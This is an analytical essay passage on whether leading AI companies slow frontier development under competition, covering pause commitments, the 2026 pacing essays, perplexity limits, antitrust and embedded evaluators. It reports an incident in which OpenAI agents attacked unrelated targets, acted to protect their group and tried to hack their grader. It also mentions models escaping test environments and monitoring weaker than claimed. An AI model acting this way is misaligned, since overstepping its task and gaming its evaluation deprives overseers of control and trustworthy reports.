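The effect on the record could be large. Suppose that of 100 dangerous technologies, developers raced to build 40 and abandoned 60 for selfish reasons. If historians have good records of 90 percent of the races but only 10 percent of the abandoned projects, they will know of 36 races and 6 abandoned projects. They would conclude that developers hold back 14 percent of the time, when the true figure is 60 percent.

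Secrecy biases the record in the other direction, because some apparent cases of restraint may be programmes that nobody has discovered. If Pasechnik had not defected and the Soviet Union had kept its biological weapons programme secret, the Biological Weapons Convention might now look like proof that two rivals can give up a weapon without inspections.

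## What AI companies have done under competition

Unlike Truman and Nixon, several heads of the leading AI companies have said that the technology they are developing could kill everyone, themselves included. Their conduct is therefore some direct evidence of whether that fear makes competitors slow down.

### How promises to pause became conditional

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with another project and help it instead if that project was safety-conscious, shared OpenAI's values and came close to AGI first. But OpenAI alone would judge which projects qualified, and it has continued to compete with all its rivals.

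Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 was more specific. It sorted AI models into safety levels, modelled on those for laboratories that handle dangerous germs, with stronger security and safeguards required at each higher level. Anthropic said it would pause training if its models reached a level before the safeguards for it were ready. That December, OpenAI promised to stop developing any model that it still rated "critical", the highest of its four risk levels, after adding safeguards. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies, including Google, Meta and xAI, promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they would set themselves.

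AI companies soon added exceptions for competition to their safety policies. A 2024 revision let Anthropic consider weaker safeguards if a rival was passing the same danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, on the assumption that Anthropic would then add little to the total risk. Grace's simple games and the RAND model use the same assumption. In February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Two months later, OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it would first check that overall risk would not rise much and would announce the change.

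In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development on its own. It argued in its new policy that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones could no longer do useful safety research. Jared Kaplan, one of the company's founders, told Time that stopping would not help anyone if competitors were racing ahead. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) quotes a similar statement from the company, that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" but would not start the wider deliberation it wanted. Anthropic still committed to delaying development if it was leading the race and its leaders thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

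That remaining promise fits the model by Roussel and colleagues, in which a clear frontrunner has more reason to pause than one of two equal rivals. The original promise put Anthropic in the position of Hume's farmers. It required little of the company while the danger levels were far off, and once they came closer, only Anthropic's reputation held it to the promise.

### The September essay

In September 2026 the companies began to talk about slowing down together. OpenAI had already paused some development after its agents compromised Hugging Face. On 11 September, Sam Altman told staff that OpenAI was open to slowing alongside other leading laboratories, according to Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay the next day.

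Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems. Amodei writes that this had drastically sped up progress since about the summer, and that it could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control the results. The second is the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program grading them. They did little damage, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and that this could cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

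Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because models then were too weak to show the behaviour researchers needed to study. Current models show plenty of it, so an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This resembles Bostrom's advice to reach the advanced system quickly and pause there.

The plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
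2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, above all China.

Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*, describes the later steps in more detail. For the second, Amodei favours capability "checkpoints". For example, a model able to escape the usual test environments would need certified evidence of good behaviour before release. The third step has four possible levels. Amodei considers a ban on using AI for biological weapons feasible and a shared system of pre-release testing hard to enforce. He thinks a speed limit on self-improvement, modelled on the Cold War arms limitation treaties, is barely possible and a full pause is unlikely any time soon.

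Anthropic committed only to the first step, which adds scrutiny without slowing anything. The other steps depend on rivals or governments. Amodei wants an extra year or two, but he puts the American lead over China at no more than six to twelve months in most cases. To gain that much time, the United States would have to give up its lead, widen it or bring China into an agreement. Amodei hopes to widen the lead through tighter export controls and a crackdown on distillation and theft.

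### How other leaders replied

Altman agreed within hours and promised evaluators the same access. Elon Musk, whose SpaceX owns xAI, wrote "Dario is right" (Grech, 2026, *Dario Is Right*). Parekh also lists the heads of Google DeepMind and Microsoft as supporters.

Altman's version of pacing was milder than it first sounded. In a post two days later, quoted in 财联社's *OpenAI CEO详谈放慢AI发展脚步原因* (2026), he explained that pacing did not mean stopping and that progress would remain fast. He wrote that pacing was worth its downsides and that competitive pressure did not excuse recklessness. He also asked for government help with international coordination, but wanted the companies to do what they could first. Constantin's *Sam Altman* (2026) reported this as a refusal to wait for Congress.

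Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, spoke out against a slowdown two days before the essay appeared. President Trump called the idea a "sick conspiracy" that would hand China an advantage, and asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. Huang has a stake in the outcome, as Amodei does, because Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies use to compete. Trump's question is still fair, because an industry that asks for rules may expect them to hurt somebody else.

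The administration did not reject the whole plan. According to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), a later White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated steps similar to embedding evaluators across the industry. The White House also set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

### The November proposals

Amodei published the second essay on 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading. It proposes a law for companies at or near the frontier, with five elements: risk assessments, testing by the government or licensed third parties, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and thresholds beyond which a company could not train or deploy a model without better safety and security.

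The speed limit is a waiting period. For 60 to 90 days after a company finishes a significantly better model, it could not use that model to improve the capabilities of later ones. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, lists what Anthropic had begun to do voluntarily:

- It would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in capabilities research, though safety staff could use it at once.
- It had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment.
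- It had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving over 100 more.
- It had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

Amodei called these steps experiments rather than permanent commitments. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident prompted the training delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

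OpenAI proposed a different kind of limit. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that the logarithm of this score was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and had fallen to about 0.76 when OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68. In a passage quoted in Davidmanheim's *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026), he proposes that developers commit to a common limit and cross it only after a concrete advance in monitoring AI behaviour.

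A common limit could help, as a known threshold helped Barrett and Dannenberg's players keep their pledges. But a score of 0.70 at OpenAI does not mean the same as 0.70 at Anthropic, because each company scores its models on its own private code and companies split text into pieces of different sizes. Kaplan also objected that a cap on the first stage of training would push companies towards improving their models at later stages. On Anthropic's figures, GPT-4o and OpenAI's later model o1 had almost the same perplexity, but o1 scored 142.5 on a capability index and GPT-4o only 127.

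Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think that limiting pre-training perplexity would do some good but that companies could game the limit (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*). OpenAI took a small unilateral step towards openness by publishing its perplexity figures. Pachocki acknowledged that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

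### Whether development has slowed

No published measurement shows a slowdown. From August to October 2026, the nonprofit evaluator METR studied Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives the range as 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how researchers analyse the benchmarks, and 1.4 times if they include other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI. It found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration in the next year.

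Other measurements point the same way. Larsen and colleagues describe a remarkable acceleration in OpenAI's own perplexity figures over the past year or so. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) bases the conclusion in its title on METR's tests of public models. All three measurements came before the November measures, so they cannot show whether those will work, but they do show that September's calls for restraint followed a period of faster development.

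In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting research group, estimates how much delay the newer measures might achieve. The figures are medians from a model with wide uncertainty.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait after every new model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
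| 60- to 90-day wait after every new model | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

The six-week training delay would push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues during the delay. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. Amodei calls the six weeks "very substantial", since leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and six weeks is about half of a three-month lead. But if Lifland is right, Anthropic gave up only a few days of its lead, and the delay did little to weaken its position or hold back dangerous capabilities. The company may still lose some sales if a new product arrives late.

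OpenAI may have made a larger sacrifice. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote on 30 November that the company had paused training and evaluation of its top models in September, "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI". The Rupture Brief notes that their essay names no outside verifier. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that OpenAI had also delayed the launch of its Astra model that month to strengthen safeguards. Musk and the head of Google DeepMind endorsed pacing, but neither is known to have delayed a model because of it.

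The table sorts these acts by what they depended on.

| Act | What it depended on |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's September pause and delayed launch | Nothing its rivals did, though an accident came first |
| Anthropic's evaluators, 14-day wait and training delay | Nothing its rivals did, but Anthropic can reverse them |
| Exceptions in Google DeepMind's and OpenAI's 2025 policies | Rivals taking similar precautions |
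| OpenAI's proposed perplexity limit | Rivals accepting the same limit |
| Amodei's checkpoints and 60- to 90-day wait | Mainly a law that binds every leading company |
| Musk's endorsement | Nothing, and it committed xAI to nothing |

### The antitrust obstacle

Under American law, a company may slow down on its own, even if it expects competitors to do the same. Companies may also lobby together for a law requiring restraint. But the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to limit output is one of the clearest violations. Customers who win such a case can collect three times their losses.

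A good motive may not protect AI companies from antitrust law if they agree to slow down. In a 1978 case, an association of American engineers argued that competitive bidding would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition itself was dangerous, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Courts are usually more lenient towards shared technical standards, so AI companies would probably face less legal risk in agreeing on how to test a model than on how fast to build one.

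The first essay therefore asked for a narrow antitrust waiver. Less than a week later, on 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they claimed that the leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement. The subscribers will have to show an actual agreement, since similar statements and conduct are not enough. But the threat of such suits gives lawyers a reason to keep rivals from talking, even where talking would help the rivals trust one another.

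Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse and propose other ways to structure safety talks. Their suspicion is reasonable, because companies that meet to discuss safety could also delay better products to keep earning money from existing ones. In November, most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. The Justice Department can already tell companies whether it would challenge a planned agreement, but its answer does not stop customers from suing. A US exemption also would not apply abroad, and Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, observes that the companies have nobody to ask for one in Europe.

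This is a serious obstacle to an agreement on speed, but not to restraint in general. It does not explain why a company would fail to slow down on its own, and a law that set the pace for everyone would remove it.

### What evaluators inside companies can see

Rivals usually learn about a company's AI model when it comes out. An evaluator inside the company can see whether a training run has begun, how much computing power it uses, and whether staff are observing a 14-day wait. Evaluators could make the pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model more stable by reporting cheating sooner.

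In October Anthropic announced that six METR staff had received access similar to its employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations. All four publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to postpone publication. A postponement would matter for pacing if evaluators discovered that a company was secretly speeding up, because its rivals would learn of it later.

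METR's earlier work shows both the value and the limits of access. In an October review, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models had been low in July, but mainly because the models had limited abilities. Non-public evidence led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it appeared. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence behind the assessment's main conclusions. Anthropic said the details could speed up other developers.

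Vaynman and Volpe found the same difficulty with arms control inspections. Evaluators can partly avoid it by publishing a conclusion, such as whether a training run has started, without the technical details, but rivals then have to trust the evaluators.

The political scientist David Karpf doubts that they should. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that bank supervisors, on whom Amodei models the evaluators, can rely on the threat of government fines. Evaluators who work beside much better-paid Anthropic employees may also hope to join them. Karpf compares the arrangement to the one between the energy company Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, which failed to stop Enron's fraud. The comparison is harsh, since METR has already published conclusions that embarrassed Anthropic. But the arrangement is voluntary, so Anthropic can end it, and might be most tempted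 to when evaluators have found something important.

### The money at stake

Anthropic has strong financial reasons not to slow development. Fortune reported in November that the company's revenue had reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Quarterly growth had slowed from about 144 percent to 47 percent, and the company had an operating loss of $567 million, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. It had also committed to spending about $895 billion in the future, mostly on computing and infrastructure.

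At the third quarter's rate, those commitments equal about 13 years of revenue. The share sale in November raised $81 billion, about 9 percent of the total. Anthropic can meet its commitments only if revenue keeps growing quickly or it raises much more money, and investors are more likely to invest if they expect rapid growth.

If Anthropic's revenue grew by another 47 percent, it would reach about $25 billion in the next quarter. Setting all of that growth back by six weeks would reduce the quarter's revenue by about 16 percent, or $4 billion. The delay that Anthropic announced would probably cost far less, because the company can keep selling and improving its existing models. But a real six-week halt might cost roughly $4 billion, and a year-long halt would cost far more.

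Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). Investors may have valued the company's reputation for safety or expected the delay to cost very little, but a single day's rise cannot show their reasons. In September, by contrast, AI shares had fallen on the first trading day after the leaders called for a slower pace.

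### Why the companies might ask for restraint

Sincere fear explains some of this record. Amodei gave high estimates of the danger before the recent essays, and Anthropic has moved costly staff out of the research that earns it money. Even Karpf thinks Amodei's concern is genuine, but says commercial ambition outweighs it, since Anthropic did not delay its share sale. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf argues that Amodei's moral concerns and self-interest cannot be aligned.

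Amodei describes a way competition can reward caution. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and those companies then tend to take more interest in the practice. A company that needs scarce researchers may therefore adopt a precaution out of pure self-interest. This can lead more companies to use evaluators and safety teams, which cost little compared with computing, but it is much less likely to lead them to pause for a year.

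A desire to protect an established position would also explain the requests for legislation. Karpf notes that Amodei wants the government to require the testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. A common speed limit would also tend to keep companies in their current order, and Amodei says coordinated pacing need not sacrifice commercial advantage. But the proposed law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so it would spare small competitors. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei also opposes using the law to weaken liability or to prevent states from passing stricter laws. A company that wanted only to protect its position would probably ask for both.

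Regulation has also hurt Anthropic recently. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for faster government action on AI. Parekh writes that the government took Anthropic's best models off the market for about three weeks, days after Amodei asked it to block dangerous systems. Asking for more such powers in September was a risky way to seek an advantage.

The training delay might simply have saved money. Computing contracts were pushing Anthropic into a loss, and the delay could have freed its machines to serve customers or finish models it had already begun. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether the pause was just a normal gap between training runs. Evaluators with access to the training schedule could settle this. Saving money is a weaker explanation for the transfer of more than 100 staff, who cost as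 much in their new jobs.

Wanting a good reputation before the share sale would explain the September essay better than the November measures. The essay came about two months before the sale, when a reputation for responsibility could have attracted investors or softened the reaction to its warnings. By late November Anthropic already had the investors' money, though its founders and staff still gained from a higher share price. OpenAI's leaders supported pacing after Altman had ruled out a share sale in 2026, so they had less need to impress investors right away.

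### Critics who want more restraint, or less

Lifland supports most of Amodei's proposals but thinks they cannot make the risk very small. Lifland thinks doing so would take many years of slower development. Because that is far longer than the American lead over China, it would require an international agreement. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that it is serious. If negotiations failed and China was determined to race, Lifland thinks the United States should resume as slowly as it could without losing.

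The RAND and Leuven models give some support to the United States pausing first. In a trust game, a visible American pause could raise China's confidence enough to make restraint its best reply. In a prisoner's dilemma, the pause would only give away part of the American lead, but the United States would probably discover this before losing all of it.

*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares Anthropic's 14-day wait to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog. If Anthropic built six more generations of models before reaching the most dangerous abilities, the waits would add only 12 weeks in total.

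On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's dropped pause commitments. More than 1,000 people signed within a week, including the AI pioneer Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want faster progress, so although they agreed that Anthropic's conduct conflicts with its words, they did not agree on which should change.

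People who oppose any slowdown mostly argue that it would benefit China. Amodei accepts part of this argument, and rejects a full pause because he does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. His dispute with Trump is therefore partly about how much of its lead the United States can safely give up. Losing six weeks would shorten a lead of six to twelve months by between 12 and 23 percent.

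### How the record compares with the models

The companies have mostly behaved as the models predict for rivals that fear a catastrophe but do not trust each other. They have taken steps on their own when these delayed them by days or weeks, and asked for agreements or laws when the delay would be longer. This behaviour is consistent with both a prisoner's dilemma and a trust game, because in either game a company gains from a law that binds everyone, as DuPont did from limits on CFCs. The two games could be distinguished only by what a company did once it was confident that its rivals had slowed down.

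The industry's growth also makes racing look attractive. If a company's profits grew forever at the rate Anthropic's revenue grew in the third quarter, and safety research moved at half speed, Fudenberg and Koh's formula would favour racing up to a yearly risk of about 54 percent. That is far above the risks that company leaders have mentioned. The figure would be much lower if growth soon levelled off.

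The response to the Hugging Face incident fits Tan's model less well than the rest of the record does. The model implies that an accident should do little to restrain rivals, but the incident led OpenAI to pause some of its work and gave Amodei one of his two reasons for slowing down. It may have mattered because it showed each company that its own systems could fail, as well as its rivals'. A company that had thought itself the safest would then have less reason to hurry.

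Anthropic also differs from the frontrunner in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, who lets the laggard catch up. Amodei wants to slow down while keeping the American lead as large as possible. By that model's logic, American rivals that have almost caught up might accept a slowdown on those terms, but China would have little selfish reason to accept one while it was behind.
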